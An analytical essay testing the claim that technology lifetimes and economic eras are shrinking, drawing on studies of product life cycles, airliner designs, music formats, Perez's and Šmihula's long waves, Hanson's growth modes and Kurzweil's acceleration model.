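A technology that people can adopt quickly may be just as easy to drop, but fast adoption can also help it last, because other companies build products around it and users get used to it. The household figures include examples of both. The video recorder went from 10% to 50% of American homes faster than anything else on the list, and manufacturers made the last ones in 2016. Radio spread almost as fast in the 1920s, and according to The Geography of Transport Systems' *US Household Penetration of Telecommunications, 1920-2025*, it remained in almost every household. The landline telephone, which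 took 32 years to go from 10% to 50%, lasted for generations but was down to about a fifth of households by 2025.

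## How long do technologies hold their place before something displaces them?

Alvin Toffler's 1970 bestseller *Future Shock* popularized the idea that product lifetimes are getting shorter. Toffler relied on two researchers of the 1960s, Frank Lynn and Robert Young. Lynn had measured how long a discovery takes to become a product, and Young how long a product takes to reach its peak output, but neither had measured how long products lasted after that.

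### From laboratory to shop

In 1964 the US Congress set up the National Commission on Technology, Automation and Economic Progress to find out whether automation was about to cause mass unemployment. Lynn's *An investigation of the rate of development and diffusion of technology* (1966), written for the commission, examined 20 major innovations in fields including electronics, plastics, light metals, food and drugs. Lynn divided the time before launch into two stages. Incubation ran from the basic discovery until a firm or agency committed money to a commercial product, and commercial development ran from then until the launch. The commission's report, *Technology and the American Economy* (1966), gives the average length of each stage in years.

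| Period | Incubation | Commercial development | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1885–1919 | 30 | 7 | 37 |
| 1920–1944 | 16 | 8 | 24 |
| 1945–1964 | 9 | 5 | 14 |

At this pace the total halves about every 35 years. Nearly all of the fall is in incubation, so the main change was how quickly people saw a use for a discovery. Turning a discovery into a product took a year longer in 1920–1944 than before 1920, and only two or three years less after the war than in the earlier periods.

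Each row rests on about seven innovations, so the mix of innovations affects the average. Federally funded innovations took 19 years in all, compared with 31 for those funded by private industry, and consumer products took 20 years, compared with 34 for industrial ones. A higher share of government projects in the post-war group would have lowered its average even if neither government nor private projects had become faster.

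In another study for the commission, the economist Edwin Mansfield followed 12 innovations in four industries and found only a slight and unclear tendency for newer ones to spread faster. The commission concluded that the pace of change had increased in recent decades, but without any sharp break. It also noted that steam and diesel locomotives had run side by side for at least thirty years, and that the DC-3, a 1930s airliner, was still flying.

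### Thirty-four years, then eight

Young found a sharper change. Production of household appliances introduced in the United States before 1920, such as the vacuum cleaner, the electric range and the refrigerator, peaked an average of 34 years after introduction. For those introduced between 1939 and 1959, such as television and the electric frying pan, the average was eight years.

A later study, *Extent and Impact of Incubation Time in New Product Diffusion* (Kohli, Lehmann and Pae, 1999), provides data to check this. It gives launch dates and years to peak sales for 32 consumer durables, with sales data up to 1992. The averages below group these products by launch date, keeping Young's two periods separate.

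| Launched | Products that had peaked | Average years from launch to peak | Products that had not peaked by 1992 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1920 | 6 | 24 | 0 |
| 1920–1938 | 9 | 25 | 0 |
| 1939–1959 | 6 | 21 | 0 |
| After 1959 | 7 | 9 | 4 |

The time to peak fell by three years instead of 26 between Young's two periods. The products differ somewhat from his, but the main reason for the gap is probably when he was working. Of the six products launched between 1939 and 1959, only the clothes dryer had peaked by 1964. Black-and-white television peaked in 1965, colour television in 1968 and the microwave oven in 1987. Anyone in the 1960s who averaged only completed spans was bound to get a low figure for recent appliances.

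The sharp fall in the last row of the table has at least partly the same cause. That row's average leaves out the video recorder, the personal computer, the CD player and the mobile phone, whose sales were still rising when the data ended.

### An apparent halving when nothing has changed

It is possible to calculate how large this effect can get. Suppose a technology's lifetime is random, with an average of 30 years that never changes, and that a technology is equally likely to end in any year of its life, however old it is. Lifetimes then follow an exponential distribution. Among technologies that began *a* years ago, the ones that have already ended lasted on average

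30 − a / (e^(a/30) − 1) years.

| Technologies that began | Share that have ended | Average lifetime of those that have ended |
|---|---|---|
| 100 years ago | 96% | 26 years |
| 50 years ago | 81% | 18 years |
| 20 years ago | 49% | 9 years |
| 10 years ago | 28% | 5 years |

A researcher who counts only finished technologies would conclude that lifetimes had fallen from 26 years to five. The average nearly halves in a decade between the last two rows, which is the rate Kurzweil claims. The fall also gets steeper towards the present. For very recent technologies, the average is slightly less than half the time since they began, so it halves each time that interval halves. This is the same hyperbola as in the milestone lists, and it also reaches zero at the date of the calculation.

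The correction is to divide the total years that all the technologies have been in use, including those still running, by the number that have ended. Of 100 technologies that began ten years ago, 28 have ended after an average of 4.7 years and the other 72 have each lasted ten. Their combined use is about 850 years, which divided by 28 gives about 30 years. The same calculation gives about 30 years for every row of the table.

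For the appliances, Kohli and colleagues provide another way to include the unfinished cases. They fitted the Bass model, a standard formula for the sales of a new product, to all 32. In this model *p* is the rate at which people buy without being influenced by earlier buyers, and *q* is the strength of that influence. Sales peak at

t\* = ln(q/p) / (p + q).

The estimates of *p* and *q* put the peak at about 13 years for the mobile phone, 14 for the video recorder, 15 for the CD player and 17 for the personal computer. Including these products raises the median for those launched after 1959 from 9 years to about 13, compared with 24 for the 21 older products. Some of the shortening is therefore real, but the median fell by less than half over the roughly four decades between the two groups' average launch dates.

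Even 13 years may understate how long good products take to catch on, because a short rise can mean either that a product reached everyone quickly or that few people wanted it. The electric knife peaked two years after launch and the trash compactor after three.

The best-known academic study of shortening is open to the same objection as Young's. William Qualls, Richard Olshavsky and Ronald Michaels (1981), in *Shortening of the PLC* (the product life cycle), examined 37 household appliances. They divided each appliance's early life into an introductory stage of slow sales and a growth stage of rising sales. The introductory stage shrank from 12.5 years for appliances launched in 1922–1942 to 7 years for those launched in 1945–1964 and 2 years for those launched in 1965–1979. The growth stage shrank from 33.8 years to 19.5 and then 6.8. But in 1981 the oldest appliance in the last group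 was sixteen years old, so none in that group could have shown a growth stage close to 33.8 years.

Lynn's figures are less likely to understate recent incubation times. Commercial development of all 20 innovations had begun by 1950, so discoveries made after 1945 could not have averaged nine years of incubation. Lynn must therefore have grouped the innovations by when development began or ended, not by the date of discovery. Each row contains completed cases, and a long incubation could appear in the last row as easily as in the first.

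Kohli and colleagues did not find Lynn's trend in their own sample. They also measured incubation time, from the last patent before launch to the first year of substantial sales. It averaged 8.3 years, ranging from zero for the electric knife to 23 for the dishwasher, and had almost no correlation with the year of launch (0.02). The two results can both be true because the measurements start at different points. The time from discovery to finished invention may have shrunk without any change in the time from finished invention to mass market.

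### The second firm to make it

The largest proportional decline in any of these studies is in the time before a new product attracts competitors. Agarwal and Gort (2001), in *First-Mover Advantage and the Speed of Competitive Entry, 1887-1986*, measured this time for 46 major product innovations in the United States. The average fell from almost 33 years at the start of the twentieth century to 3.4 years for innovations of 1967–1986, equivalent to halving about every 23 years.

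The last figure, unlike the first, was limited by when the study appeared, since an innovation of 1980 could not yet have gone 33 years without a rival. In the worst case, where the average gap stayed at 33 years and the study counted only rivals that had arrived by 1986, the gaps in the last group would average about six years. This limit could therefore account for much of the fall, but probably not all of it.

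Agarwal and Gort attribute most of the change to knowledge and skilled people moving more easily between firms, which eroded the first firm's cost advantage, and some of it to growing markets. Both explanations concern who makes a product. A second company making refrigerators does not displace the refrigerator, and more makers and lower prices may make it harder to displace.

Business writers often treat imitation and substitution together. *First-mover/pioneer strategies* (2012), a handbook review chapter, concludes that competitors now seem to respond faster to a pioneer, "both in terms of imitation and substitution". Faster imitation shortens one company's monopoly, but a paradigm's lifetime gets shorter only if substitution comes sooner. The 46 innovations provide no evidence about whether it does.

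### New models of the same machine

Barry Bayus, a marketing scientist at the University of North Carolina, found little systematic evidence in a 1994 article that product life cycles were getting shorter. In 1998 he published a study of desktop computers sold between 1974 and 1992, a market where shrinking product lives would seem most obvious. *PC Product Lives Getting Shorter?* (1998), a press release from INFORMS, the society that published the study, reports that neither the models nor the technology inside them stayed on sale for less time as the years passed, and that manufacturers had not systematically shortened the lives of the products in their own ranges.

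Bayus attributed part of the conventional wisdom to differing definitions of "product". The word can mean all desktop computers, those with a particular generation of processor, or a single model from a single maker.

Buyers can also mistake a growing number of models for shorter model lifetimes. With five times as many models on sale, new ones appear five times as often, even if each stays on the market as long as before.

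Bayus's data cover only the first two decades of one industry, so they cannot show whether computer models lasted longer than the products of earlier industries. The record for aircraft is longer. *Scaling Trajectories in Civil Aircraft (1913-1997)* (Frenken and Leydesdorff, 2010) assembles data on 143 airliners. In the series from the Douglas DC-3 to the MD-11, a new model appeared every 5.6 years on average. The average interval was 6.2 years for Boeing's jets from the 707 to the 777 and 8 years for Fokker's aircraft. Intervals were usually considerably shorter before the Second World War, so the gap between airliner models has grown.

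### When is a new aircraft a new technology?

Frenken and Leydesdorff also found a way to distinguish a new model from a new technology without relying entirely on a historian's judgement. They described each airliner by its engine power, wingspan, fuselage length, take-off weight, speed and range. Dividing each of these six numbers by each of the others gives thirty ratios, which they rescaled so that they add up to one. If *p* stands for the ratios of an older aircraft and *q* for those of a newer one, the distance between them is

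I = Σ qᵢ log₂(qᵢ / pᵢ).

If engineers enlarge every characteristic of an aircraft by the same factor, all thirty ratios stay the same and the distance between the old and new aircraft is zero. A large distance means that the designers have changed the proportions, which they usually have to do when the principles change.

By this measure, the industry has had two long periods of scaling, one with piston engines and propellers and one with jets and turbofans. During the first, Douglas doubled the speed of its airliners and raised their weight and range fivefold between the DC-3 of 1936 and the DC-7 of 1956. That period ended because propellers work badly near the speed of sound. Engineers understood this before they reached the limit and had already begun developing alternatives.

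The DC-3's basic design led for 22 years, until the Boeing 707 entered service in 1958. The 707's basic design, with jet engines and swept-back wings, has led for the 68 years since. If the piston era is dated from the first airliners, around 1920, it lasted 38 years, still well short of 68. Turbine-driven propeller aircraft still fly short routes, so jets have not fully displaced propellers.

The industry as a whole also took longer to settle on a common design in the second paradigm, the jet era. In the first, it began to scale one design only after the DC-4, which followed the DC-3 within a decade. In the jet era, it did so only after the Boeing 767, which entered service 24 years after the 707.

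In *Technological Discontinuities and Dominant Designs* (1990), Philip Anderson and Michael Tushman studied breakthroughs in the American cement, glass and minicomputer industries. They counted an advance as a breakthrough if it improved cost or performance far beyond what the industry had achieved before. Cement makers adopted the rotary kiln in the 1890s and Thomas Edison's much longer kiln in 1909, then had no comparable breakthrough for more than half a century. In minicomputers, integrated circuits and semiconductor memory arrived within a decade of each other.

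Comparing cement with minicomputers suggests that breakthroughs have sped up, but the record within cement suggests the opposite, since breakthroughs were most frequent in its early decades. Comparing an old industry with a young one mixes the effect of the date with that of the industry's age. Separating them would require comparing the first fifty years of cement with the first fifty of minicomputers, but minicomputers did not last that long as a separate kind of machine.

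### Records, tapes, discs and files

Recorded music has had a series of formats that all do the same job, with annual sales figures for each. *Cyclical Phenomena in Technological Change* (Coccia, 2020) used data from the US recording industry's trade association for 1973 to 2019. We can work out how long each format stayed ahead from the years in which one overtook another in revenue.

| Format | First sales | Peak revenue | Overtook | Years before the next format overtook it |
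|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cassette | 1964 | 1990 | 8-track tape, 1980 | 11 |
| CD | 1983 | 2001 | cassette, 1991 | 21 |
| Download | 2004 | 2012 | CD, 2012 | 3 |
| Streaming | 2005 | not yet | download, 2015 | 11 so far |

The figure for the cassette is on the high side, because vinyl records, which had led for decades, still earned more than either kind of tape in 1980.

Downloads fit the halving claim well. If the CD's 21 years in the lead from 1991 were typical, a format that took over in 2012 should have led for about five years, and downloads led for three. Streaming does not fit, because by the same calculation it should have led for about four years and lost its place in 2019.

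The division between the last two formats is also debatable. Downloads and streams are both compressed files sent over the Internet, and differ only in whether the listener keeps a copy. If they are counted as one format, it overtook the CD in 2011 and has led for 15 years. There is then no three-year lifetime for downloads, and no format after the cassette has been short-lived.

Coccia instead measured the whole span from a format's first revenue to its last, and got 89 years for vinyl, 17 for the 8-track tape, 41 for the cassette and 36 for the CD, an average of 46. The true spans for vinyl and the CD are longer by an unknown amount, because both were counted as ending in 2019, the last year of the data, when Americans were still buying them. CDs brought in almost $700 million in 2018. The cassette's end is uncertain too, since the paper gives both 2005 and 2008. The apparent decline across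 the four formats, which already has one exception, therefore depends on uncertain end dates.

The choice of end dates also affects Coccia's main conclusion, that a format's rise takes longer than its fall. The rising phase averages 61% of the cycle across the four formats, but the falling phase has not finished for the CD or for vinyl, which collectors still buy new.

### A quick takeover can end a long reign

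In 1971 two researchers at General Electric, John Fisher and Robert Pry, proposed a simple formula for how one technology replaces another. If *f* is the new technology's share of the market, then

ln(f / (1 − f)) = b(t − t₀),

where *t₀* is the date at which it reaches half. The formula is a straight line on a suitable chart, and *b* shows how fast the takeover goes. People sometimes use a faster takeover as evidence of faster technical progress. Fisher and Pry warned against this, in a passage that Coccia (2019), in *Killer Technologies*, quotes. They wrote that the speed of substitution is "not a simple measure of the pace of technical advance", because it depends on how unequal the two competitors are.

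We also can't infer how long a technology had been in place from how quickly it was displaced. In one case from Coccia's paper, the farm tractor displaced the horse in the United States between about 1920 and 1960. Forty years is quick for such a large change, but animals had pulled ploughs for thousands of years before then.

An old technology can also regain the lead after a new one overtakes it. Ashish Sood and Gerard Tellis (2005), in *Technological Evolution and Radical Innovation*, plotted the performance of 14 technologies in four markets, including computer memory and printers. They found that performance stayed flat for long periods and then jumped, and that some pairs of rivals crossed several times or never. In the usual account, a new technology starts below the old one, crosses it once and stays above it. Performance does not directly show which technology customers were buying,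 but a researcher who dates displacement from the first crossing will sometimes record a displacement that did not happen.

Takeover times vary widely even among the lithography machines that chipmakers use to print circuits. *Innovation Ecosystems and the Pace of Substitution* (Ron Adner and Rahul Kapoor, 2016) compares ten transitions between generations of these machines from 1972 to 2009. Some new generations displaced the old quickly, while others took many years or failed. The length of a transition depended on the surrounding equipment rather than on when the transition happened. A new machine spread slowly if it needed light sources, masks or coatings that did not exist yet, or if better versions of those components could still improve the old machine.

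How long a technology appears to last here also depends on how broadly it is defined. Each of these ten transitions replaced one generation of machine with another, but most of the replacements still printed with visible or ultraviolet light. Optical lithography as a whole continued through these changes, in what Henderson called its "unexpectedly long old age".

### Thirty-two appliances, four decades later

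The appliances that Kohli and colleagues studied also show how long product categories last. All 32 were on sale in the United States by 1983, so as of 2026 each has had at least 43 years to disappear. Black-and-white television and the video recorder have gone. LEDs are replacing the fluorescent lamp, and the cassette deck survives in a small niche. Shops still sell nearly all the others, including the electric knife. Products like these now reach their first sales peak sooner than they did in the 1920s, but sales rarely went into lasting decline after that peak. In these data, refrigerator sales first peaked in 1937, and Americans have bought far more refrigerators since.

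The sample contains only successful products, so it does not represent all products that companies have launched. But it excludes failures among old and new products alike, and the successful products launched after 1959 have been as hard to displace as the older ones. Four products in the sample have disappeared or are disappearing, and two of them, black-and-white television and the fluorescent lamp, date from the late 1930s.

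Individual models of computers and airliners do not show shorter lives. There is the least evidence on underlying technologies, the level closest to Dosi's paradigms. Jets have held their place longer than piston airliners did, cement makers waited longer for their third breakthrough than for their second, and the lifespans of music formats have both risen and fallen. Researchers chose these few cases because good records existed, and the average lifespan could easily have declined moderately without the decline appearing in them.

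A fall to one sixth, which the halving claim implies for the years since 2000, would be easier to detect than a single halving. If lifetimes are exponentially distributed, the standard error of an estimated average is roughly the average divided by the square root of the number of endings. With ten endings in an older group of technologies and ten in a newer one, a halving could pass for chance because it would be only about one and a half times the standard error of the comparison. A fall to one sixth would be about four times that error. Researchers could detect it by comparing ten technologies that took over in the 1980s with ten that took over after 2010, as long as they defined the technologies at a similar level of detail and accounted for those still in use.

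## Are the great technological eras of the economy getting shorter?

Economic historians also divide the past into eras much broader than those of the jet airliner or the compact disc, and name each after technologies that reorganised the whole economy. There are only a handful of such eras, so the length of each depends heavily on where the historian puts its boundaries.

The economist Carlota Perez set out one of the best-known schemes in a 2002 book, *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital*. Perez counts five revolutions and dates each from a single event. Stratechery, a newsletter on the technology business, lists them:

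- 1771: Richard Arkwright's mill opens in Cromford, England
- 1829: the *Rocket* steam engine runs its test for the Liverpool–Manchester railway
- 1875: Andrew Carnegie's Bessemer steel plant opens in Pittsburgh
- 1908: the first Ford Model T leaves the factory in Detroit
- 1971: Intel announces its microprocessor in Santa Clara

The gaps between revolutions are 58, 46, 33 and 63 years, an average of 50. Wladawsky-Berger (2017) summarises the interval as 40 to 60 years, although two of the four gaps fall outside that range. The second and third gaps were each about a quarter shorter than the one before. Continuing that trend would have put the next revolution around 1933, but it came in 1971. As of 2026, the fifth era has lasted 55 years.

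Perez dates each era from a "big bang" rather than from the invention of its technology. Shortform's *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital Summary* describes a big bang as a breakthrough that attracts investment and inspires engineers and entrepreneurs. Cars had been on the road for more than twenty years before the Model T, and electronic computers had been running for 25 years before the microprocessor. If we dated the information age from ENIAC in 1946 instead, the last gap between start dates would fall from 63 years to 38, and the present era would already be 80 years old.

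In Perez's scheme, a revolution begins with an installation period, when investors pour money into the new technology until a crash. A deployment period follows, when the technology spreads through the rest of the economy. The canal panic of 1793 came 22 years after Arkwright's mill, and the railway panic of 1848 came 19 years after the *Rocket*. The dot-com crash of 2000 came 29 years after the microprocessor, so the installation period has not become shorter either.

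In a passage quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2024), Perez treats AI as part of the information revolution that began with the microprocessor, not as a sixth revolution. She says the privatisation of the Internet gave that revolution a fresh push in the 1990s, and AI "may plausibly evolve as a third leap". Dating a sixth revolution from ChatGPT in 2022 would put it 51 years after the fifth, almost exactly the average of the earlier gaps.

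### Four sets of dates

In the 1920s the Russian economist Nikolai Kondratiev described long waves of growth and stagnation in capitalist economies, each lasting 50 to 60 years. Joseph Schumpeter and others later linked these waves to clusters of innovations. Šmihula (2009), in *The waves of the technological innovations of the modern age*, argued that waves of innovation have no fixed length and that each is shorter than the one before. He found it strange that most economists insisted on waves of equal length.

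The table compares his dates with Perez's and with two other schemes he describes. One is the Kondratiev sequence as later writers extended it, and the other is by the economist Christopher Freeman.

| Scheme | Starting dates | Years between starts | Age of the last era in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perez | 1771, 1829, 1875, 1908, 1971 | 58, 46, 33, 63 | 55 |
| Kondratiev, extended | 1780, 1840, 1890, 1940, 1980 | 60, 50, 50, 40 | 46 |
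| Freeman | 1780, 1848, 1895, 1941, 1973 | 68, 47, 46, 32 | 53 |
| Šmihula | 1600, 1780, 1880, 1940, 1985 | 180, 100, 60, 45 | 41 |

In three of the four schemes, the completed eras get shorter or stay the same length. But in the extended Kondratiev scheme and Freeman's, the present era has already lasted longer than the one before it. That would be true even if a new era had begun with ChatGPT in 2022. In that case, the eras could keep getting shorter only in Šmihula's scheme.

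Two of Šmihula's decisions account for much of the steep decline in his row. He added a 180-year wave starting in 1600, the "financial-agricultural revolution", which covers Dutch banking, the first stock exchanges, crop rotation and new breeding methods. None of the other three schemes includes it. He also merged Freeman's first two waves, water power and steam power, because he blamed the stagnation between them on the Napoleonic Wars rather than on the exhaustion of a technology. If we leave out the wave of 1600 and restore Freeman's boundary of 1848, the gaps are 68, 32, 60 and 45 years, with no steady trend.

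Šmihula says the years he gives for the waves are only for guidance. He cites Toffler's *Future Shock* when he states that the waves are getting shorter, but Toffler's sources, Lynn and Young, had not measured how long technologies last. Šmihula reasonably asks economists why cycles must be equally long. But someone who expects waves to shorten can choose boundaries to fit that expectation as easily as someone who expects equal lengths.

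His forecast lets us test the theory. He expected the information wave to last about thirty years and a "biomedical-hydrogen revolution" to take over between 2015 and 2020 and end by about 2035, with the largest profits moving to sectors other than computing. In 2026, hydrogen is still a marginal fuel for transport and spending on AI chips has soared, so it is hard to argue that the information wave ended on schedule.

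Šmihula's article dates both the whole of each wave and its innovative phase. The innovative phases get steadily shorter, lasting 140, 60, 40, 30 and 15 years. This pattern doesn't hold in a later version of the list, in Wikipedia's *Technological revolution*, which moves the last phase from 1985–2000 to 1975–2021. That makes it 46 years long, about 50% longer than the phase before it.

Even on Šmihula's original dates, waves shorten far more slowly than Kurzweil's claim requires. The wave that began in 1600 lasted 180 years and the one that began in 1940 lasted 45, so their length halved twice in 340 years, or once every 170 years.

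### Two dozen technologies since the Neolithic

A general-purpose technology is one that people use across most of the economy and improve for decades, such as steam or electricity. In *Economic Transformations* (2005), Richard Lipsey, Kenneth Carlaw and Clifford Bekar listed about two dozen since farming began. Wikipedia's article *General-purpose technology* gives approximate dates for them. One entry, nanotechnology, was still a forecast, which leaves 23 to count.

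| Period | Technologies | Number | Years per technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9000–1200 BC | domesticated plants, domesticated animals, smelting, wheel, writing, bronze, iron | 7 | 1,100 |
| 1200 BC–AD 1400 | water wheel | 1 | 2,600 |
| 1400–1780 | three-masted sailing ship, printing | 2 | 190 |
| 1780–1900 | steam engine, factory system, railway, iron steamship, internal combustion engine, electricity | 6 | 20 |
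| 1900–2000 | motor vehicle, aeroplane, mass production, computer, lean production, Internet, biotechnology | 7 | 14 |

More than half the list falls in the last 2% of the time it covers, and this part is also divided more finely. Railways and steamships are listed separately from the steam engine that powered them, and the car and the aeroplane are listed separately from the internal combustion engine. Lean production has its own entry although it is a way of organising mass production with less stock and waste, and so does the Internet, although it is a way of connecting computers.

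If we count each of these families once, the period from 1780 to 1900 has steam, factories, internal combustion and electricity, or one technology every 30 years. The twentieth century has mass production, computing and biotechnology, or one every 33 years, so the acceleration between the two periods disappears. If we merge the oldest entries in the same way, into farming, metals, the wheel and writing, they arrive about 2,000 years apart. The contrast between ancient and industrial times is therefore much too large to come from the choice of entries, but the apparent speed-up since the industrial revolution could come from that choice.

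Other people could merge the entries differently. In *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy*, Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey accept that marginal cases may stay uncertain. They define general purpose technologies by their characteristics, not by their effect on the economy, and include some that have a single purpose. Their broad definition is reasonable for their work, but it leaves a lot of room for disagreement about what to count when one or two entries determine whether change in a century looks fast or slow.

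The list also records when technologies arrived but not when they fell out of use, so it doesn't show how long they lasted. People still grow crops, write, smelt ore and use wheels. The three-masted sailing ship and the steamship have clearly been replaced, but most of the others are still in use.

### Two million years in three parts

The economist Robin Hanson tried to use data to identify the boundaries between economic eras. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000) uses estimates of world product, the total output of the human economy, from two million years ago to the present. In his account, growth comes in modes, each with its own constant doubling time. A faster mode starts as a small part of the economy and eventually dominates it.

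To join an old mode with output *x* to a new one with output *y*, Hanson used the formula

total output = (xᵃ + yᵃ)^(1/a).

When *a* is 1, the formula adds the two together. A larger *a* makes the change of mode more abrupt, and an *a* close to zero makes it very gradual. The best fit had an *a* of 2.4 for the switch from foraging to farming, which competed for the same land and labour. For the switch from farming to industry it was only 0.094, perhaps because farming and industry helped each other grow. In the table, the years in the lead follow from Hanson's dates.

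| Mode | Doubling time | Became dominant | Years in the lead | Doublings of world product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | 2 million | 8.9 |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | 6,900 | 7.6 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | not finished | more than 9.2 |

Farming dominated the economy for about 1/290 as long as foraging did, yet world product doubled a similar number of times under each. If an era ends once the economy has grown by a roughly fixed factor, faster growth makes later eras shorter. Hanson suggests that a new mode of growth may need an economy of a certain size before it can work.

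The odd date for industry results from the gradual transition. Hanson counts a mode as dominant once its contribution exceeds that of everything older, and with so small an *a*, industry doesn't reach that point until 2020. He also credits the mode with growth before that date, so it can already have more than nine doublings. In another version, Hanson simply added four exponentials. This produces an extra mode between farming and industry, with a doubling time of 58 years, which lasted from 1730 until industry overtook it in 1903 with a doubling time of 15 years. Hanson had trouble saying what this extra mode was. It produced only 3.2 doublings, so the regularity depends on the choice of formula.

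The rule also fails for shorter eras. World product doubled once during Perez's first era (1771 to 1829), with a doubling time of 58 years, and about four times during her fourth (1908 to 1971), with a doubling time of 15 years. Yet the two eras were about the same length.

### Two speed-ups and a forecast

Hanson calculated that a new mode resembling the earlier ones would double world product every one to three weeks. It would be due for replacement after eight or nine doublings, or about four months. He thought such a transition might come within the next century, and one possibility he mentioned was that computers would replace most human labour.

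The evidence for this is extremely thin. Three modes give only two speed-ups, of about 250-fold and 140-fold. A comparison with the growth of animal brains before humans appeared gives a similar number, but brain size is not economic output. If speed-ups vary at random around some typical factor, following a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, two observations give a 95% range for the next mode from about half the present speed of growth to almost 70,000 times that speed. Hanson's preferred version put the transition anywhere from 1976 to 2120, depending on which past mode he used and how he counted doublings.

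Foraging, one of the three modes, rests on very little data. For the whole time before 10,000 BC, Hanson had two population estimates, about 10,000 people two million years ago and about half a million around 750,000 BC. Between these estimates, the population doubled 5.6 times in 1.25 million years, or once every 222,000 years. That is almost exactly Hanson's doubling time for foraging, so changing either estimate would change that doubling time and the size of the first speed-up.

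Hanson tested the method on older data. Fitted only to figures up to 1900, the four exponentials predicted that world product would grow 35-fold in the twentieth century, and it grew 37-fold. His preferred version predicted only 22-fold growth, because it put the transition to industry forty years too late.

The preferred version does worse on another test, the years since 2000. It implies a doubling time of about 13 years around 2010, falling towards 6.3 years. *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman, 2020) reports that world product took 19 years to double between 2000 and 2019. That is longer than the 15 years Hanson gave for the economy of his own time, although growth should have been speeding up.

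### Perhaps there are no boundaries

Roodman's own model has no eras at all. In its simplest form, the growth rate of world product depends on its size *y*:

growth rate = s × y^B.

Growth is exponential if *B* is zero and hyperbolic if *B* is positive, like the curves fitted to milestones and population. Roodman estimated *B* at 0.55 from data going back to 10,000 BC. At that value, each doubling takes about a third less time than the one before. He included random shocks in the model, so that a plague or a change of climate could delay growth by centuries, and most of the observations fell close to the middle of the range the model predicted. On a suitable chart, the agricultural and industrial revolutions appear as small deviations from a straight line.

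The model's median date for infinite output is 2047. Roodman doesn't expect infinite output, but he thinks the result is a reason to doubt that today's steady growth must continue. Output might rise enormously, most plausibly because of AI, or collapse because the economy has destroyed something it depends on. The model is also hard to reconcile with the steady growth of output per person in the United States, which has averaged 1.7% a year since 1820 with remarkably little change.

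Hanson also compared his modes with a hyperbola, which had an average error of 10%, against less than 2% for the modes. But his mode models have eight adjustable numbers and a simple hyperbola has three, so one would expect them to fit better. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* treats it as undisputed that the industrial phase is far shorter and faster than the earlier ones, but leaves open whether it is a new mode or a stretch of continuous acceleration. If growth has accelerated continuously, the length of an era depends on where one chooses to divide the curve.

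A third possibility is that growth within each era is linear rather than exponential. In *Additive Growth*, Philippon (2022) found that total factor productivity, the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital do not explain, rises by roughly equal amounts rather than equal percentages. He also found that the size of these steps changed from one period to another in the distant past. When something grows by equal amounts, each doubling takes twice as long as the last. On this view there would still be eras, but percentage growth would slow within each one.

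### Innovations per billion people

Jonathan Huebner, a physicist at a US Navy research centre, doubted that innovation was accelerating. For *A possible declining trend for worldwide innovation* (Huebner, 2005), he took 7,198 events since the end of the Dark Ages from a reference book by Bryan Bunch and Alexander Hellemans, and divided the number in each year by the world's population. The rate per person peaked in 1873 and then fell throughout the twentieth century. Huebner concluded that humanity had reached 85% of what technology can economically achieve and would reach 95% by 2038. He also considered another explanation, that the human brain was nearing its limits, and named artificial intelligence among the inventions that might reverse the decline.

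The total rate of innovation can rise while the rate per person falls. Huebner's fitted curve implies about 23 events a year in 1873, 41 around 1980 and 36 in 2000, so the average gap between listed events fell from about 16 days to 9, then rose to 10. By this measure, innovation was faster in the late twentieth century than in the nineteenth, but the gap did not halve in the century after 1873.

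The decline per person is striking because recency bias should have made authors list too many recent events. Huebner thought they had, and pointed to 37 separate entries for space shuttle missions. But a reference book also has limited space. The world's population more than quadrupled between 1873 and 2000, so to keep the rate per person at its peak, Bunch and Hellemans would have needed about 100 events for every year around 2000. An editor would probably not allow that much space, however inventive people had been. The Adam Smith Institute's *Are we innovating less?* reports a strong correlation, 0.865, between Huebner's index and figures from Charles Murray's *Human Accomplishment*, but other histories have limited space too.

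Replying in the same journal, Modis (2005) argued in *Discussion of Huebner Article* that innovators are a shrinking share of the world's population. If most population growth happens where few people have the education or money to invent things, innovations per head will fall even if each inventor is as productive as before.

Huebner tried to address this problem by counting patents granted to US residents, divided by the US population. These peaked in 1916, fell, and rose again in the 1990s, where his chart stopped. *Creative Accounting* (Bailey, 2005) reports that John Smart, who ran a think tank devoted to accelerating change, looked up the later figures and found that patents per head had recovered to 95% of their peak. This recovery removes most of the decline that the patents were supposed to confirm. But it is weak evidence of acceleration, because patent law changed substantially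 over the period and a patent can cover anything from the transistor to a new kind of bottle top.

Smart accepted the decline in the list of innovations but denied that technology was slowing down. He argued in *Entering a dark age of innovation* (Adler, 2005) that more and more progress happens "under the hood", where people no longer notice it as innovation, as with the computing that goes into designing and building a car. Huebner replied that an advance too small for historians of technology to notice is probably a minor one. Kurzweil dismissed Huebner's list as arbitrary, although his own evidence for acceleration included fifteen lists of milestones. If the historians who compile such lists can no longer see most of the progress, as Smart's argument implies, Kurzweil's lists can't show that it is speeding up either.

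## Is there a reason why lifetimes should shrink?

Kurzweil offers a theory of why change accelerates, in addition to his lists of events. If it is right, lifetimes might start to shrink even where they have not done so yet. He argues that each generation of technology supplies the tools for making the next, as when engineers use existing computers to design new chips, and that a technology that works well also attracts money, which speeds up its improvement. Kurzweil sees the first effect in biology too. In his account, once the Cambrian explosion had settled the basic body plans, evolution could quickly develop organs such as the brain.

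### Power, knowledge and money

In his 2001 essay, Kurzweil turned these two effects into a small mathematical model of computing. *V* is computing power per dollar, *W* is the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and *N* is spending on computation. He assumed that power is proportional to knowledge, and that knowledge accumulates at a rate proportional to computing power. Without spending, the model is

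V = c₁W and dW/dt = c₂V, so dW/dt = c₁c₂W.

Knowledge then grows by a constant percentage each year, and so does computing power. Using better tools to build better tools therefore produces ordinary exponential growth, with a constant doubling time.

The faster growth comes from spending. Kurzweil let *N* grow exponentially and made knowledge accumulate in proportion to N × V. The growth rate of computing power is then proportional to *N*, so each time spending doubles, the doubling time of computing halves. The solution is a double exponential,

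V = V₀ exp[(k/n)(e^(nt) − 1)],

where *k* is the growth rate of computing power at the start and *n* is the growth rate of spending. The essay prints a different solution, with an exponent that rises with the square of time. In that formula the growth rate goes up by equal amounts each year, not by equal percentages, so it isn't the double exponential that Kurzweil calls it, although his equations do lead to one.

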